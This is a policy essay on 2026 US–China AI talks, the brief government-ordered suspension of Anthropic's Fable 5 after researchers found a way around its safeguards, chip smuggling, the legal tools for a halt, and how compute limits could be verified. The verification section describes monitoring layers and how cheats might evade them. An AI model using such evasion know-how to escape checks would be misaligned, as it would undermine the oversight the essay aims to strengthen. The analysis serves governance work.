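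The two governments took up AI on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare the next summit. They discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese account of the meeting, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence about AI.

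After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of results. The AI sections nearly match, as the extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and stated that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't show that the governments have begun to negotiate over machines that outthink the best humans.

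Neither government agreed to inspections or to any limit on training, chips or model releases. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that nobody has made clear what each side would have to tell the other.

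The summit's other results were more specific. The leaders extended a trade truce by two months and confirmed a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). The two governments can write specific terms when both want them, so the vagueness on AI probably reflects how little they had agreed.

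### What the two presidents said about rules

Hours before the talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", that China felt the same way, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. Two days earlier he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the post next to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, in which Xi tells Trump that AI must be kept under human control and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse.

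In the same account, Trump sounds much more like Xi. He says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning, so this version of Trump's views comes only from China.

Xi said much the same in public. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented his remarks as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump. But a promise of human control doesn't forbid anything until someone defines control, and a company confident of controlling its superintelligence could make the same promise. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". China has long complained about American chip controls, so he was asking Trump to ease them as well as offering to cooperate.

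The two governments can turn the phrase into a definite commitment, as they did in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September 2026 texts contain nothing as specific.

The two governments also differ over where the talks should lead. Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" but also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Kratsios's objection would count heavily against MIRI's treaty but less against Plan A, which has no global regulator.

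### The November round

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested that the reporter ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *When Will the First Meeting of the China–US AI Dialogue Take Place?* (2026, in Chinese).

Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech on 10 November. He said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Supporters of a halt worry about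 these dangers, but officials can discuss them for years without restricting research.

A week after the speech, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and repeated his phrase about human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but Xinhua's account mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no agreed safety measure. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes'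 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two positions as contrasting approaches. When the leaders left Shenzhen, they had announced an agenda for the AI talks but no results.

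The rivalry also complicates the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Washington had just imposed new restrictions on advanced AI chips, and that Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Three days before the meeting, a reporter asked Mao about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *All Parties Should Join Hands to Promote AI Development and Governance* (Yicai, 2026, in Chinese).

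George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides may want to begin with something easy because early results build trust. That may be sound advice if there is plenty of time, but if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, talks that begin with farm trade will probably reach AI too late.

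### Washington: more worry, no limit on pace

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to win the race by removing rules and building faster. It also called for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks, and for research into controlling AI systems. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department, which he calls America's guardrail, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

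The Trump administration's tone on AI changed during 2026, though not steadily. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw its best models for a couple of weeks. Stan reports that in September, while company heads were asking for slower development, Trump called fears about AI a hoax on his social network. Before the end of the month he had agreed to a dialogue on its risks. Bessent now speaks of "the responsibilities of leadership" and of keeping human judgment in command. The administration has clearly changed its position on accidents and misuse, but not on the pace of development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

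Congress has been less hostile to regulation than the president. A budget bill included a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill against new computing capacity goes much further.

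Five days after Xi's visit ended, Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, testified before a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. So some senators were willing to hear him in the same week that the White House was ruling out global governance. But holding a hearing doesn't commit senators to passing a law, and this subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

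The Republicans did badly in the November midterms, so a rather different Congress will sit from January 2027. It could be friendlier to limits on American companies and more suspicious of a bargain with Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's changed politics, the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the things that analysts expect to strain the détente.

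Polls suggest that American voters would tolerate a slower pace. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80% chose keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, which 9% chose. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable.

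These answers are weaker support for a halt than they look. Gallup asked about AI safety together with data security, which almost everyone favours and which can be protected without a treaty. The institute's question grouped people who want safety proven first with people who want a permanent ban. Neither result shows how many would still favour restraint if they believed China was carrying on. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026, which may have moved opinion in either direction.

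### Beijing: a race to superintelligence or to wide use?

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference a year earlier. Mao describes AI as the common wealth of humanity. These statements are mostly about who writes the rules and who gets the technology. Acting on them would give China more say and fewer export controls, and none of the three proposed a cap on AI capabilities.

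China did propose one new set of controls in 2026. On 16 October it published draft export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

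People who think China is racing can point out that these rules would keep valuable technology at home and leave Chinese laboratories free to build whatever they like. More hopeful observers can reply that by deciding which models are too sensitive to export, a ministry learns a skill that any agreement would require. Both are right, but the draft restricts where AI goes, not how capable it becomes, so it is poor evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown.

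The wider dispute is over what China is trying to win. Those who think it wants widespread adoption of AI rely mainly on official plans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets for how widely AI is used rather than how capable it is. The policy aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Party's Politburo that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

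The other side points to Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced huge spending on infrastructure and said the ultimate goal was to go beyond human-level AI to superintelligence. Zhipu wants a model that trains itself. The Chinese government watches its technology companies closely, so it presumably knows of these ambitions, and it has not forbidden them.

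Perhaps both descriptions are accurate, and ministries are pursuing adoption while some laboratories pursue superintelligence. China may also emphasise applications partly because it is short of chips. If so, that emphasis could change once Chinese factories make enough of them. The data centres and engineers that serve China's AI users would be useful in a later race.

Whether China is racing to build superintelligence matters less to the prospects of a deal than the argument over it suggests. If China only wants to put AI to use, it would lose little by promising not to build superintelligence, but it would have no reason to accept MIRI's much tighter limit on training. It might also demand large concessions for giving up something it had never planned to do. If China is racing, it would sacrifice more by stopping, but its leaders would also have more reason to fear losing. The answer does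 affect the American argument for hurrying. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States is in less danger of losing a race to it and could slow down at less risk, even without a signed agreement.

Outsiders could narrow this disagreement by looking at how Chinese companies divide their computing power between training new models and serving customers, or at whether the state reserves its best domestic chips for a few frontier laboratories. Speeches about human control don't help because they are compatible with either view.

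### One dialogue, two readings

Observers disagreed in the same way about the May summit. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, found that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

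After September, optimists pointed to the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that it suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the case for starting small, and its full title continues "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". If a model escapes and each side suspects the other, officials will find it easier to believe a counterpart they have spoken to every month. Such talks can be worth having even if they never lead to a limit.

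Pessimists see the same event as evidence of how little the two can agree on. The leaders were on unusually warm terms and had just heard the heads of the main American laboratories ask for a slowdown, yet they promised only to exchange views. The precedent is also discouraging, since American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round.

We can't decide between them from the dialogue itself, because governments would set one up in either case. Suppose an observer sees a 10% chance that both governments would accept a real limit. Suppose also that willing governments would start such a dialogue 90% of the time, and unwilling ones, who might want to look responsible or calm the markets, 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, news of the dialogue should raise the observer's estimate from 10% to only about 14%. These figures are invented, but the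 update stays small whenever an unwilling government has so little to lose by talking.

Steps that demand more of the two governments would be much stronger evidence of willingness. Willing governments might have a 30% chance of letting each other inspect one of their frontier data centres, and unwilling ones a 1% chance. On those numbers, seeing both governments allow an inspection should raise the same observer's estimate that they are willing from 10% to 77%. American consent would be especially strong evidence, since Washington refuses inspections in the AI Futures Project's scenarios of failed talks. A negotiated limit would also be strong evidence if it forced a company to give up something it had planned, even if the limit were a loose one, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on letting AI run AI research unsupervised.

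Smaller signs of willingness could come sooner. The governments might publish a definition of an incident, name the offices that staff the channel, or have their experts test a model together. A real alert from a government about a dangerous failure in its own model would be stronger evidence, because it would reveal a weakness to its rival. An alert about the other side's model could just as easily be an accusation.

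A lapse in the dialogue would support the pessimists, though less strongly than inspections would support the optimists. If willing governments would let the talks lapse one time in five, because of an election or a quarrel over Taiwan, and unwilling ones three times in five, a lapse would lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the governments are willing from 10% to just under 4%. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a lapse would be weaker evidence about AI if the talks stopped only because a tariff dispute had stopped everything else. If the talks continued through such a dispute, that would suggest that both governments valued them for their own sake.

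## Whether governments could enforce a stop

Even if both governments decided to stop, they would have to make companies, officials and smugglers obey. Whether they could depends on what political scientists call state capacity, a government's practical power to carry out and enforce its decisions.

Some supporters of a deal expect frightened governments to find the capacity they need. Friedman replies that capacity is specific to tasks, so fear alone doesn't create it. China can finance infrastructure, allocate land and electricity, and tell companies what to build. It is much less suited to admitting independent auditors, disclosing military-linked work truthfully or limiting the Party's discretion. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but less power to direct companies and construction quickly. He thinks Plan A assumes that the United States can direct industry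 as China does, and that China is as open to audits as the United States.

Plan A would use outside evaluators to make up for what officials don't know. Friedman accepts that this might solve part of the knowledge problem, but evaluators can't give an agency legal authority or a way to settle disputes.

Two recent cases test his view of the United States. The Commerce Department took a frontier model off the market in a single evening, but it has failed for years to keep advanced chips out of China.

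### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

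Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration attack.

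Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that section before. Ten days before Commerce acted, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Trump had signed an order that let developers choose whether to have the government vet their models.

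Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce lifted the remaining controls that day, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

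The episode counts against Friedman's view that governments are slow to get companies to act. But officials only needed Anthropic to turn something off, which is much easier than making a company build something. A halt would consist mostly of orders to stop. Plan A would also require companies to refit data centres and put new ones in other countries, so Friedman's objection is stronger against Plan A than against the opening months of a halt.

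The order also left Anthropic free to train its next model. It may have hampered research by barring foreign staff, though Rozenshtein points out that the barred staff could include the people needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic complied at once, so nobody learned how the government would deal with a company that refused.

Amir, in his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats the suspension as evidence that a stop can't hold, since rival systems could do the same thing. The suspension does show that an order to one company achieves little. But that same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Washington could probably have restrained the other American developers too, but it would have needed Beijing's cooperation to restrain the makers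 of Kimi.

The government was better at switching the model off than at judging whether to do so. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Three days after the launch, they acted on research from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has since promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for testing. This makes the tests better informed, but it also makes the government dependent on a company it may have to overrule.

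### The chips that got through

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

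Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. Its largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which might be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

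Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. A ChinaTalk analyst later used that work to estimate about 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also used part of CNAS's method, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks. Customs records offer some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

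Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. Congress is also asking what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

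Commerce enforces the controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles many other technologies. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be orders of magnitude larger (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table gives his figures for that unit, along with the bureau's total budget from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

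| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

In one case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 20 times the enforcement unit's annual budget. Congress could easily afford a larger unit. The $301 million request is less than 0.05% of what five American companies set aside for AI infrastructure this year. A Senate committee's draft would give the whole bureau $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Training enough investigators quickly would be harder. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the bureau's funded positions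 rose only from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

Enforcement has become tougher in some ways. Kessler reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Congress is considering a bill that would require a way to check where advanced chips are. The industry's trade association called the idea potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But the export rules have loosened. Since January, the Commerce Department has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. The Institute for Progress estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could permit sales of up to a million of them.

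This failure matters more under a stricter halt. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. All 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, gathered in one place and running at 40% of full speed, would reach that cap in about an hour, and 1% of them would reach it in less than five days. Enforcing a cap that low would require governments to find almost every large stock of chips.

But the controls on chips have failed without Beijing's help, which Washington would have under a joint halt. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers can advertise. If Beijing were enforcing a halt too, it could arrest the dealers and search their customers' data centres. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that Washington can regulate it at home. The smuggling is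 therefore strong evidence that one government can't impose a halt on the other, but weaker evidence that the two couldn't each enforce one on their own territory, unless one of them secretly protected the smugglers.

### What a halt would need in law

An American president could start a halt quickly but would struggle to sustain it alone. Letters like the one in June could reach every major developer within a day. It is doubtful that judges would uphold them, because export law covers technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on in not treating remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat an AI model's reply as a release of the technology behind it. In January the House passed a bill to cover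 remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

Even if Commerce won that argument, export law would give it no obvious way to stop American citizens from training a model in an American data centre, which is the main thing a halt has to prevent. The president's emergency economic powers also mostly concern dealings with foreigners, and Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them, which might include an AI's answers. A president who simply seized the data centres might lose in court. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

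A lasting American halt would therefore need Congress to pass a law giving an agency power over training itself and money for inspectors. Friedman adds that courts would hear property and constitutional claims from the owners of laboratories and data centres, and that the states influence energy and construction. A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president could avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

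A stop that can be imposed quickly is less likely to last. A president might use letters to pause development while Congress wrote a law, much as governments have paused nuclear tests while they negotiated. A court could block the pause from the first day, so it would work best if the companies had already said they would accept it.

China would face fewer legal obstacles to a halt. The Party's leaders could order one. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, could ratify a treaty without the risk that an American president faces of losing the vote in the Senate. Chinese companies have little hope of resisting in court. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

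China would still need new rules. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion, but the rules exempt research that isn't offered to the public. A halt would have to cover that research, and Beijing would also have to ban the trade in smuggled chips. The Party can do both by decree. Friedman doubts whether it would let outsiders confirm that its own military and favoured laboratories were obeying, and neither the June suspension nor the smuggling record shows whether it would.

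### Inspecting factories or watching everyone

Critics of Plan A often say that enforcing it would require a surveillance state. Scott Alexander answers them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips.

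Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, compares this to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record what they sell. Doctors find the system maddening and patients sometimes face shortages, but most people hardly notice it. AI chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories, owned by larger companies. He expects the rules to move the chip industry from about average to around the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated, and to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent.

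Enforcing a stop probably wouldn't require inspecting people's laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could do secretly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require chips that can't train AI.

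Some of this regulation already exists. Alexander points out that the January rules on chip sales to China require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how securely those customers store the chips. He concedes that Plan A has one drawback unrelated to surveillance, which is that it would forbid companies to train new open-weight models after 2030.

Registration didn't prevent the American opioid crisis, which weakens the comparison with medicines. Registered companies shipped huge numbers of pills to pharmacies that plainly had too few genuine patients to need them. Inspectors can have all the records they need and still fail to act. But unlike a few stray pills, which can kill, a few stray chips are harmless, so a chip regulator can tolerate small leaks if it catches large ones.

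Alexander's reply also fits Plan A much better than MIRI's halt. MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would cover many universities and small companies, and its research ban would require governments to monitor the people able to do the banned work. Monitoring what scientists study and publish is far more intrusive than counting chips, even if it would never affect most of the public.

### Who controls the switch

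Even without mass surveillance, a government could abuse its power over AI by using it against companies it dislikes, and the June suspension made this fear more plausible. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone finds a flaw. An administration official blamed the order on the company's recklessness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

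Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what standard it had applied and whether it had tested other models the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to Spencer Fane, the letter that ended the suspension set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

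Alexander replies that the race itself concentrates power, and that Plan A would spread it by making companies publish their algorithms. But he is less confident of this than the plan's other supporters. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models but drop the requirement to publish.

Congress could reduce the danger by passing a law that sets thresholds for every developer, requires evidence from independent testers and lets companies appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create such a framework, and Anthropic itself has asked for a legal process that would let the government block unsafe models. These rules would slow officials down in an emergency, but they would also make a halt more credible abroad. Commerce imposed the June controls with one letter and withdrew them with another 18 days later. Beijing would have little reason to stop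 its own developers in return for an American promise that a cabinet secretary could cancel as easily.

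## Whether an agreement could be verified

Even a law that no cabinet secretary could cancel would do little to reassure a rival that couldn't check whether it was being obeyed. To check, each side would have to inspect data centres that hold the other's most valuable secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that developers produced their models and outputs as they claim, and that the models have the properties the rules require, such as a safe result on a test. For undeclared computing, they must confirm that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips.

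The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would concentrate on computing power because governments can detect, measure and withhold it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy. Inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed under a cap, but this would not show that the cap is low enough to prevent the danger, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

### Six layers of checks

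Baker and colleagues used earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, any one of them could confirm compliance by itself if fully built, so a cheater facing several would have to evade them all.

The most precise layer of verification would be inside the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that outsiders can already check that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates, and that a feature called confidential computing lets them verify which program is running in a sealed part of the chip. Under a treaty, chips would also keep a record of their work for confidential analysis. But Beijing would have to trust American manufacturers to make chips that report accurately, and Washington would have to trust Huawei to do the same. Researchers still need a reliable way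 to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design, and owners might have to replace chips that nobody can make secure.

Engineers could also add network taps to existing data centres. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. A tap copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared. There is too much traffic inside a data centre to copy easily, so in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects inspectors to take random samples there. Taps are most practical on the links to the outside world, which carry much less traffic.

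Sensors, which form another layer, would measure physical quantities such as power use. A data centre's electricity consumption indicates roughly how much computing it has done, and inspectors can subtract what the declared work should have needed:

unexplained computing = computing implied by the sensors − computing needed for the declared work

A large remainder suggests an undeclared job. Inspectors would also repeat parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. They needn't repeat much if the operator can't predict which records they will choose:

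chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number checked)

If 2% of the records are false, 150 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. Baker and colleagues treat making checks this reliable as an unsolved problem, because a cheat might design code and data to pass them.

The last three layers, which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, depend on people. They might reveal a hidden data centre, which devices inside the declared ones can't detect. The same formula gives a rough idea of how likely they are to work. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody will is 95%, but if each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to 26%. These figures are invented,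 and nobody knows which is nearer the truth, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but governments could easily abuse the technology.

Whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Cheats can probably get around the chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but as of July 2025 engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

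According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, governments could probably verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built devices and a shared data centre, verified by both sides, that could analyse evidence without revealing it. In the report's assessment, the prospects are much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices in areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Two rivals could therefore check a limit on training more easily than a ban on autonomous drones.

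### What each proposal would inspect

MIRI's draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations, so its members would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, whistleblowers' tips and challenge inspections, which a member can demand at a site it suspects. Members would move the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes adding tamper-resistant controls to the chips later, which would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

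Under Plan A, the United States and China would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. They would also count the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. The two countries would then move almost all their chips into licensed data centres, which Scott Alexander calls "whitesites" on Astral Codex Ten. Each would let the other's auditors in to check that the monitoring devices were working.

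A census requires each government to know where its own chips are. Beijing may not be able to account for the chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo worries that China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it wasn't hiding these chips in a secret project. He would rather the United States repeal its export controls than keep enforcing them badly.

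A halt is easier to check than a slowdown once inspectors are inside the buildings. Under MIRI's proposed halt, they would mostly need to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Plan A allows some training and research, so its inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work that might look much the same.

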